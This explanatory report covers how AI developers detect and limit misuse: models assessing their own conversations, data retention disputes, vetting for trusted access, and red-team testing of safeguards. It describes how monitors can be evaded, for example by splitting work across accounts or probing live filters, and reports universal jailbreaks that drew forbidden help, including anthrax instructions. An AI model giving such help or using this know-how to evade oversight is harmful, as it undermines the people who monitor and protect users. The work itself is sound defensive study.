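Scoring every conversation with a strong model would be expensive, and weak models miss a lot of misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, which is to have Claude assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

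The method takes little extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. By the end of a reply, the cache already covers the conversation. If the conversation is 20,000 tokens long and the instruction and assessment together take 60, Claude has to process only those 60 new tokens. A separate classifier can't use Claude's cache, so it would have to process all 20,000 tokens, and often a long set of written rules as well.

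*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation for self-assessment at under 2%. That may be more than the roughly 1% or less that Anthropic's newest live classifiers add, but those were built to detect weapons requests, while self-assessment covers every kind of misuse, from fraud to child abuse.

According to the article, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments. Claude was trained to imitate these assessments but not the rest of each conversation, so that it would not learn to imitate harmful content. Reinforcement learning then scored Claude on correct formatting, on identifying the violation and its category and subcategory, on recognising whether Claude had refused, and on setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

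On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with a 1% false-positive rate, according to 凤凰网. When all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud were removed from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. This matters because monitoring has to detect kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include in the training data.

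The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, not with human experts. If the stronger classifier misses a disguised weapons project, Claude can miss it too without lowering the score. The two probably miss some of the same cases, especially since Claude learned the task from another Claude model.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a related objection. A jailbreak that got the model to help may still influence it when it reviews the conversation, whereas a separate classifier took no part in that conversation. However, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* found that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning they may answer a request that they would call harmful if asked to judge it. Asking the model to judge the conversation afterwards could therefore catch some of what refusals miss.

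Self-assessment doesn't catch all misuse, particularly when attackers can see the result. When Anthropic tested it as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports, because they could see which requests triggered it and try again. Anthropic instead uses it in the background, where attackers can't see the verdict. A jailbreak that also misleads the assessment will still go unnoticed, so separate classifiers remain useful.

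### What a 1% error rate means for reviewers

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful (both numbers are invented). At Fable 5's rates, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Spending two minutes on each flagged conversation would take about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days.

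A live filter that blocked 1% of harmless conversations would be intolerable for many users. A background flag interrupts nobody, so the company can accept more errors, but it still has to choose which flags a person reads, and the priority score helps with that choice. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its security team the accounts with several high-risk flags in a day.

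Grouping conversations by account can make weak evidence much stronger. If an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. For an account with five harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, that chance is about 93%. A rule that sends accounts with three or more flags to a reviewer would catch most accounts like the second and very few like the first.

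False flags are unlikely to be independent. A toxicologist whose work resembles poisoning will collect them every day for the same reason. And an attacker who spreads five conversations across five accounts produces at most one flag per account, so a rule that requires more than one flag on an account catches none of them. The company then needs another way to link the accounts, such as a shared payment card or similar activity. If the attacker also splits the project into harmless-looking requests, there may be no flags to group.

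### What monitoring has caught, and when

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations. Through monitoring, Anthropic learned of the attackers' new method and disrupted the campaign. This limited the damage but did not prevent the intrusion attempts.

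Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has since exposed misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes two cases. In one check, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the American clearing house for such reports. In September 2026, it also led the company to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. The first case is a success for the new method but a serious failure of the older ones, because misuse on that scale was not subtle.

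Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers a wider range of people and organizations, including commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and criminals who ran a network of fake dating apps. One operation, linked to Iran, used Claude to help target American naval forces, according to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026). Zhang and colleagues conclude from the threat report that AI-assisted attacks have spread well beyond state groups to criminals and politically motivated hackers.

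Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and states that they aren't typical. The report therefore can't show which kinds of misuse are most common, and no list of caught cases can show how many operations the company missed. OpenAI's reports have the same limitation. According to Dataconomy, one covered more than 40 disrupted networks, but those could be nearly all of the networks or a small fraction. A rising count might mean more misuse or better detection.

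The near-absence of Fable and Mythos models from Anthropic's cases is also hard to interpret. Fable's stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers. But Fable was available for only the last three months of the roughly nine-month period, and people who misuse the strongest models may also be better at hiding.

Companies could use a method that ecologists use to count animals to estimate how many misuse operations they miss. If one detection method finds 40 operations, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together the methods find 50, so about ten remain undetected. The estimate assumes that the methods fail independently. If both tend to miss the same well-hidden operations, the true number is higher, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

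Companies could also publish the time between an account's first harmful request and its ban, or hire testers to run simulated operations and report how many the monitors catch. Outside researchers can't easily do this because they lack access to frontier companies' monitoring systems, as *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* points out.

### Why companies objected to storage

Monitoring over time conflicts with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want these contracts. Automated checks can still score each request before the provider discards it, but the provider cannot later link it to other requests.

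When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it ended zero data retention for its strongest models and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so the company needs to keep data long enough to compare them. Anthropic said it would not train on the data but, as Help Net Security observes, didn't explain why 30 days was the right length. Thirty days is too short to compare the steps of an attacker who takes one every six weeks.

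Customers generally accepted the security argument, but many in regulated industries still found the models difficult to use. To let another company hold sensitive data, they had to notify their own clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. They also objected to Anthropic's staff reading flagged conversations. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and the customers' own staff already had the training and clearance to read them.

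OpenAI used the dispute to distinguish itself by previewing a system in August 2026 that would let businesses use its most advanced models without this kind of retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' approaches. Anthropic developed its own alternative with more than 100 customers.

### Monitoring data the developer can't read

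Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets a customer keep its logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login details. Alerts go to the customer, which must provide staff to investigate them, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

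*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026. While the system was in development, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This was commercially understandable, but Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring it had called necessary.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests, which are kept in storage the customer controls. Another version keeps the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own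 records and can share relevant content if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models. It may do so where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, under an arrangement called Safety Retention. The main arrangements differ in who can read a flagged conversation:

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | Who can review flagged content |
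|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default API logs | OpenAI's servers, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing with OpenAI storage | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | The customer, or OpenAI if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic |
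| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report apparent abuse material. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

Customer-run review should work well against a thief using a bank's AI account or an employee misusing it, since the bank wants to stop both and knows what its staff should be doing. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the people it is about. OpenAI's category and severity signal offers some protection in that case. Separate storage may also make it harder to spot an attacker who uses accounts at several companies, since no reviewer can read all the logs together.

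The privacy of these systems depends on technical guarantees as well as contracts. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data from the machine's operator, and remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what software is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are awkward because a customer may have to reveal confidential content to prove that a flag was wrong. Investigations are also awkward because OpenAI promises customers written notice before it moves them to Safety Retention, so a malicious customer would learn that people might start reading its flagged conversations.

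## Deciding who may use the strongest capabilities

A security tester hired by a hospital and a criminal who wants to extort it may both ask a model for a working attack on the same server, in the same words. A classifier can't tell the two requests apart, so the developer has to find out who is asking. Under trusted access, the developer vets users and gives approved users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. GovAI classes this kind of access control, along with monitoring, as a deployment safeguard.

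Vetting changes how much blocking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, one use in a million was misuse, and a classifier's false positives were justified only if the average misuse did at least about 560 times as much harm as an ordinary exchange did good. If vetting cut misuse to one in 100 million, that threshold would rise to about 56,000, and the same classifier would be much harder to justify. The hundredfold cut is hypothetical, and whether a real programme could come close depends on how good its checks are.

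### From application to withdrawal

A company applying for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives its name, a contact person and its planned work. The person submitting the form then has to pass a check of a government-issued ID and give basic business details. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires proof that the applicant belongs to the organisation and may apply on its behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission, so a pharmacology department should get approval for work on toxins more easily than a marketing firm.

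The biology form also covers the institution's controls, such as channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. A named person has to watch for insider threats. Applicants attest to all this themselves. OpenAI can ask for documents, but an applicant's attestation is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

Approval covers only certain tasks. Cyber customers may test security and study vulnerabilities, but only through their own staff, and they may not target live systems without authorisation. Biology customers may do only the research described in their approved application.

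Monitoring continues after approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's 30-day data retention also applies to vetted Mythos users, with a temporary exception for some cyber customers. OpenAI relies partly on its customers, who must report suspected unauthorised access immediately in the cyber programme and within 24 hours in the biology programme.

OpenAI can suspend access without a refund at its "sole discretion", and neither set of terms provides for an appeal. If someone uses a customer's login in breach of the terms, the customer must cover any resulting claims against OpenAI, and in the cyber programme the usual limits on liability don't apply. This liability gives a large company's lawyers good reason to police its staff, but it could also deter a small security firm that one such claim would bankrupt.

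### What each programme unlocks

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Within about two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose them because an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

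That approach could never reach most users, so a week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with stronger safeguards than the otherwise identical Mythos 5. The gap between the two has since narrowed. Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs still go to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The safeguards also worsen results for some users who have no interest in hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

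Security teams outside Glasswing can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which first offered reduced safeguards on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the program into three tiers, so that a team can apply for the level its work requires (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic also worked with the US government to develop the Life Sciences Verification Program, which serves the same purpose for biologists.

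OpenAI's cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that approved defenders could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs and study malware.

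| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June 2026, chosen for the importance of their software | Mythos models for finding and fixing flaws | Research biology |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply and pass vetting | Fewer cyber blocks on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos | Research biology |
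| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Professional biology research on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos | Everything that the other safeguards cover, including cyberattacks |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals and companies | Dual-use security work | Unauthorised access, data theft, resale without consent |
| Government Trusted Access for Cyber | Approved users supporting a government mission or protected infrastructure | Defensive work for that mission | Offensive operations, general corporate security, commercial products |
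| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's mainline models for approved research | Research outside the approved application |

Much of what the last column lists for OpenAI comes from its contracts. OpenAI can punish a customer who breaks a contract, but only a classifier or a refusal can stop the offending request. OpenAI also requires a separate application for access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model.

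In April 2025 Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, and restricted access to selected organisations, which could use it free for research. Google is also a Glasswing partner, so its own access to Mythos depends on a competitor's vetting.

Another option is to give people the model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

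This lowers the risk enough to serve far more people with less vetting. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, who might use a weaker model to turn one into an attack, especially if the code is an open-source library that thousands of companies run. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to verify when anyone can download a copy. Anthropic argues that defenders generally gain more than attackers from knowing about flaws, which is true only if defenders install the fix in time.

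### Borrowed logins and trusted insiders

An identity check establishes who opened an account but is weak evidence of who is using it six months later. Criminals can steal a login, or an approved user can lend one to a colleague. According to Anthropic, companies that copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers already use thousands of fake accounts. Those ordinary accounts are easier to open than identity-checked ones, but they show how much effort people will put into getting access.

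The risk of a login reaching an attacker grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each organisation has 20 logins, and one login in 10,000 is stolen or lent to an attacker each year. With 200 organisations, that happens about once every two and a half years. With 200,000, it happens 400 times a year. These rates are invented, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Developers therefore have to rely more on monitoring as they widen access.

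Resellers put another company between the developer and the user. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling trusted access without its written consent, and its government programme also bans building the access into products for others. Anthropic's plan to put Mythos inside partners' products relies on such intermediaries. Offering access through a product is safer than reselling a login because the product limits what users can request, but its security depends on how well each partner enforces those limits.

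Vetting is weakest against insiders, who pass every check because their credentials are real. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A National Academies review later found the scientific evidence less conclusive than the government had suggested. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone who would easily have qualified for a life sciences access programme.

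A whole institution can also be the attacker. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A laboratory in such a programme could have a respectable name, a biosafety committee and a plausible vaccine project, so checking its paperwork would probably not reveal the weapons work.

### Who waits and who is left out

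If 200,000 organisations need access, even 200 Glasswing partners are only one in a thousand of them. Biologists have also waited for access. When Fable 5.1 came out later in 2026, the life sciences programme had enrolled only its first participants. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Delays in approving users matter most in cybersecurity, where open-weight models are only about six months behind frontier models. A defender who waits three months for approval could lose about half of that head start.

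The institutional checks also favour large organisations. A university probably has a misconduct office and someone responsible for insider threats, but a three-person biotech company probably has neither. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its cyber programme is more accessible to independent researchers because individuals can verify their own identity. That check is reasonable if the lowest tier unlocks relatively safe abilities, but proof of identity is poor evidence that someone should have help with a dangerous virus.

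Access also has commercial value. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the June expansion. Selective access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too risky to release openly. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Smaller competitors without Mythos have to compete with them, and Anthropic, which decides who gets access, profits from the companies it selects.

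The initial choices are still defensible. A neutral public body trying to protect as many people as possible would probably also have started with Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, because so much of the world runs their software. The case for letting Anthropic decide is weaker when it comes to the two-hundredth security company, because several applicants may be equally deserving and one may be a large customer of its own.

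### Whether governments should do the vetting

A government can check criminal records and intelligence about front companies, which an AI developer mostly can't see. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, people already need to pass an FBI security risk assessment before they can handle listed dangerous microbes and toxins. A comparable check could cover the most dangerous biology capabilities of AI models, and one approval could be valid at every AI company. Rejected applicants could have a legal right to an explanation and an appeal, and the agency would earn nothing by approving a big customer.

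Governments are already involved, mainly as partners and customers. Anthropic is expanding Glasswing with the US government, and its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5.2 through a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

But a government agency that breaks into foreign networks may want some software flaws to stay unfixed, so it shouldn't decide which defenders get the best tool for finding them. If every company relied on the same approval, one forged identity could also open accounts at all of them. Government vetting could easily be slower than company vetting, particularly if one agency has to process hundreds of thousands of applications.

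Foreign researchers have the most to lose. Glasswing reached more than 15 countries in early June 2026. Anthropic could not apply that month's American export controls user by user because it had no way to check nationality in real time. After the controls, Mythos 5.1 went at first only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit international partners. A company deciding alone might also have excluded some of them, but it would have had a commercial reason to let them in.

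An independent vetting body could avoid some of these conflicts. It could inspect laboratories, vouch for competent people who work alone and hear appeals against the companies' decisions. It would need funding that didn't depend on approving applicants, and it still couldn't search police or intelligence files without a government's help.

The best arrangement is probably for governments to check people and institutions for the few capabilities that could contribute to mass casualties, an independent body to inspect laboratories and hear appeals, and the companies to set technical limits and watch for misuse. Most cybersecurity work doesn't justify an FBI check, and requiring one would leave many defenders without the tools while attackers moved to open-weight models. Even for biology, the American government would have to decide which other countries' background checks it trusts, or a qualified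 virologist in Nairobi would have no way to apply.

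## How safeguards are tested by attacking them

Developers can easily check whether a classifier blocks plainly harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on Anthropic's own set of harmful cybersecurity requests that the test can no longer measure improvement. But attackers disguise their requests and keep trying after a refusal. Someone has to attack a safeguard to find out how well it withstands these tactics.

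### Bounties, experts, automated attackers and single layers

In a bounty programme, a company gives outsiders a set of harmful questions and pays those who get the model to answer them. Many people with different ideas take part, so the results show how hard it is for a motivated outsider to get those particular answers. The company has little control over how skilled the participants are, and the best attackers may not take part because they have better-paid work.

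Government testers are fewer and more expert. AISI employs about 100 people from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer to fix. That time is a rough guide to what a well-resourced group could do, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

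An automated attacker is an AI model that tries to get past another model's safeguards. Anthropic's attacker has no safeguards of its own. It can call the protected model up to 400 times and learns which calls the safeguards blocked. Each task runs in an isolated environment and has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a set of files. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

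The attacker stays the same, so a developer can compare successive models fairly. This is harder with human testers, who improve between rounds. But safeguards can become good at resisting one attacker, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to a limited set of cases. The tasks can also be too easy. SC Media reports that Anthropic described those in one test of Fable 5 as "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage".

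Some tests attack only one layer. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra's refusals without the classifiers. The testing company 10a Labs did roughly the reverse, spending 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware from the weaker Opus 4.8 while Fable 5's safeguards protected it. Such tests help a developer see which layer to repair and how much protection would remain if another layer failed. They don't show how strong the complete system is, because different layers tend to miss the same requests.

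OpenAI also measures how Astra's resistance changes as an attacker makes more attempts. For a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that the model resists all of them is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of resisting every one of 1,000 attempts, a model can fail no more than about one attempt in 20,000. A model that scores 99% on single prompts fails one in 100, which is far short of that standard.

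### How one bounty programme works

Cunningham and colleagues describe the bounty programme that Anthropic used to compare its four classifier systems. Participants received access to the protected model and tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions they were given about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted their attempts with their own estimates of how long the work had taken.

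A vague overview of a dangerous subject shouldn't count as a successful jailbreak, so the programme needs a way to score detail. Language models do the scoring, in four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model uses those answers to write a rubric, which lists the key pieces of information that a detailed answer contains.
3. When a participant submits an answer, repeated calls to a language model check how many items on the rubric it covers.
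4. The answer passes if it covers at least half as many items as the unprotected model's answer.

If the unprotected model's answer covers 16 items, for example, a participant's answer has to cover eight. An attack that passes on at least six of the eight questions is a high-risk vulnerability. The discovery rate is the number of these vulnerabilities per query. The researchers count queries only from participants who had more than 5% of them refused, since some people may have used the access for ordinary work.

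The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, and participants earned more for each additional question they got the model to answer. For the two later systems, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut those for narrower ones. It also paid a 5% bonus for each answer at least three-quarters as detailed as the unprotected model's. It replaced four of the eight questions and let participants practise on the old ones with their rubrics, which improved the submissions.

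Under these cut-offs, an attack that produces six half-complete answers counts as a high-risk vulnerability, but one that produces five perfect answers does not, even though a real attacker might need only one. The scoring can also exaggerate the danger because it only counts the items covered, so an answer can pass without containing the hardest step. The rubric comes from a model's own answers, so a participant's answer could also pass by repeating the model's mistakes.

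The rewards also affect who takes part. Even if the one high-risk vulnerability found in the production-grade system had earned the full $35,000, participants would have averaged about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours they spent, not counting any smaller rewards. A skilled security consultant can earn much more than that with less risk of being paid nothing. The bounty is therefore better evidence of how well the system resists enthusiasts than of how well it would resist a state that can put a salaried team on the problem for months.

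### What AISI has found

AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023. By late 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks reliably got the models to give forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Safeguards had nevertheless improved. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, attacking both with requests related to biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

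But AISI gives only one time for each system, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose two systems are equally strong, and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute spent on either. One search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of cases. The improvement is probably real, especially since the public attack that defeated the first system failed against the second, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain. AISI also cautions that getting an answer from a model may not indicate risk, because the test does not measure whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

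The gains were concentrated in biology. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies also reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found that even within a well-defended category, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

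More recent results suggest that cybersecurity safeguards have become harder to break, but not hard enough to stop an expert team. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps, The Decoder reports. For GPT-5.6, as mentioned earlier, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology, though that figure came from a different model and wasn't specific to cybersecurity. AISI's testers also gain experience, so a safeguard that took them six hours to break in 2026 may be stronger than one that took six hours in 2024.

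In May 2026, a reporter watched four AISI experts try to get past the safeguards of a chatbot that The Star's article does not name. The chatbot refused at first, but they eventually got it to give step-by-step instructions for making anthrax. According to the article, AISI had by then found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it also makes the model less capable. Both attacks that Anthropic measured on Claude Opus 4 did so, but a study published in May 2026 found that some jailbreaks reduce capability by less than 5%.

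AISI found almost no sign that more intelligent models are harder to jailbreak. It compared models' scores on GPQA's science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates. Those rates were averages over several kinds of harm, so the relationship could be stronger for a single kind.

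AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences, and Davies agrees. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it has not improved enough to match. Developers therefore can't assume that safeguards which protected one model will protect its successor. Astra is more capable and more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes the gain in robustness to additional safety training.

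### What it means to find nothing

Anthropic and its contractors have reported several attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that found little or nothing:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific tasks |
| Fable 5, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
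| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Fable 5.1, 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 harmful and dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

A test's result depends partly on what counts as success. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic decided that one was permitted defensive work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. In four of those ten, the testers produced a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but someone mainly interested in whether attackers can combine models to build exploits might still count these four cases as failures of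 the safeguards.

A simple rule converts a run of failed attacks into a limit on how often attacks succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

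The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. The result, 3/*n*, is the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

The public bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about one in 33,000. To show that a system meets the standard of one failure in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 attempts without a success.

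Even if the success rate is at most one in 33,000 per attempt, attackers could still succeed by making many attempts. If the true rate were exactly at that bound, another group making 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. However many attempts testers make without success, they cannot rule out a high chance that an attacker making the same number would succeed.

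The attempts aren't independent either. A participant may send thousands of slight variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad, they all fail together. Counting serious efforts instead of prompts may be more realistic. High-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's two-stage cascade took participants an average of 33 hours to find. If a serious effort against Fable 5 takes about as long, the bounty's 1,000 hours amount to about 30 efforts, and the upper bound becomes 3/30, or 10% per effort. At that rate, if 20 outside groups each made one serious effort, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would succeed.

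The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. For the two-stage cascade, 569,000 bounty queries without a universal jailbreak give an upper bound of one in 190,000. That bound did not apply to the outside experts who broke the cascade, because they used methods that the bounty participants had not. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that beat the strongest deployed classifiers.

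A newly discovered kind of attack can succeed close to 100% of the time, however many older attacks have failed. Another 100,000 failed attempts of the old kind would lower the calculated upper bound on the success rate but make the system no safer from the new one. Testers learn more by recruiting people with different skills, giving them more information about the safeguards, or paying them to spend months on one approach.

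The research organisation FAR.AI reports its negative results as a cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a success rate per prompt is, but both apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

### From test results to a safety case

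To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk remaining after all the safeguards is acceptable. Knowing that a jailbreak takes experts seven hours isn't enough. The nuclear and rail industries have long used safety cases, and AISI published an example for safeguards against AI misuse in May 2025.

A very simple safety case covering biological weapons might go as follows, with invented numbers. Without safeguards, 1,000 people a year would try to use the model to plan an attack. Red-teaming suggests that a jailbreak takes about 30 hours of skilled work, and the developer estimates that 2% of these people have the necessary skill and patience, which leaves 20. The developer monitors usage and bans half of them before they succeed, which leaves ten. The model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one for one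 in 1,000 of the people who get it. The model would then cause 0.01 additional successful attacks a year, or one a century. The developer still has to argue that this is acceptable given how many people an attack might kill.

Only the 30-hour figure comes from attacking the safeguards. Developers have no experiment that can measure how many people want to build a biological weapon, or how many of them would give up after a weekend of refusals. If 20% would persist instead of 2%, the expected number of attacks would be ten times as high. The uplift estimate is also uncertain, because the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive.

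The example also assumes that all attackers have to find their own jailbreak. Suppose someone posts one online and the developer takes a month to fix it. About 83 of the 1,000 people would try during that month, and nearly all of them could get past the live safeguards. If monitoring still stopped half, about 42 would get the model's help, four times as many as in a normal year. How quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak can therefore matter more than whether the first one took 30 hours or 60 to find, and a safety case needs evidence about both.

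A safety case can also fail because the safeguards don't run as designed. Even a carefully argued case for Anthropic's biology classifiers would have been wrong about the contractor platforms. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end. Those tests should include routes to the model meant only for staff and contractors.

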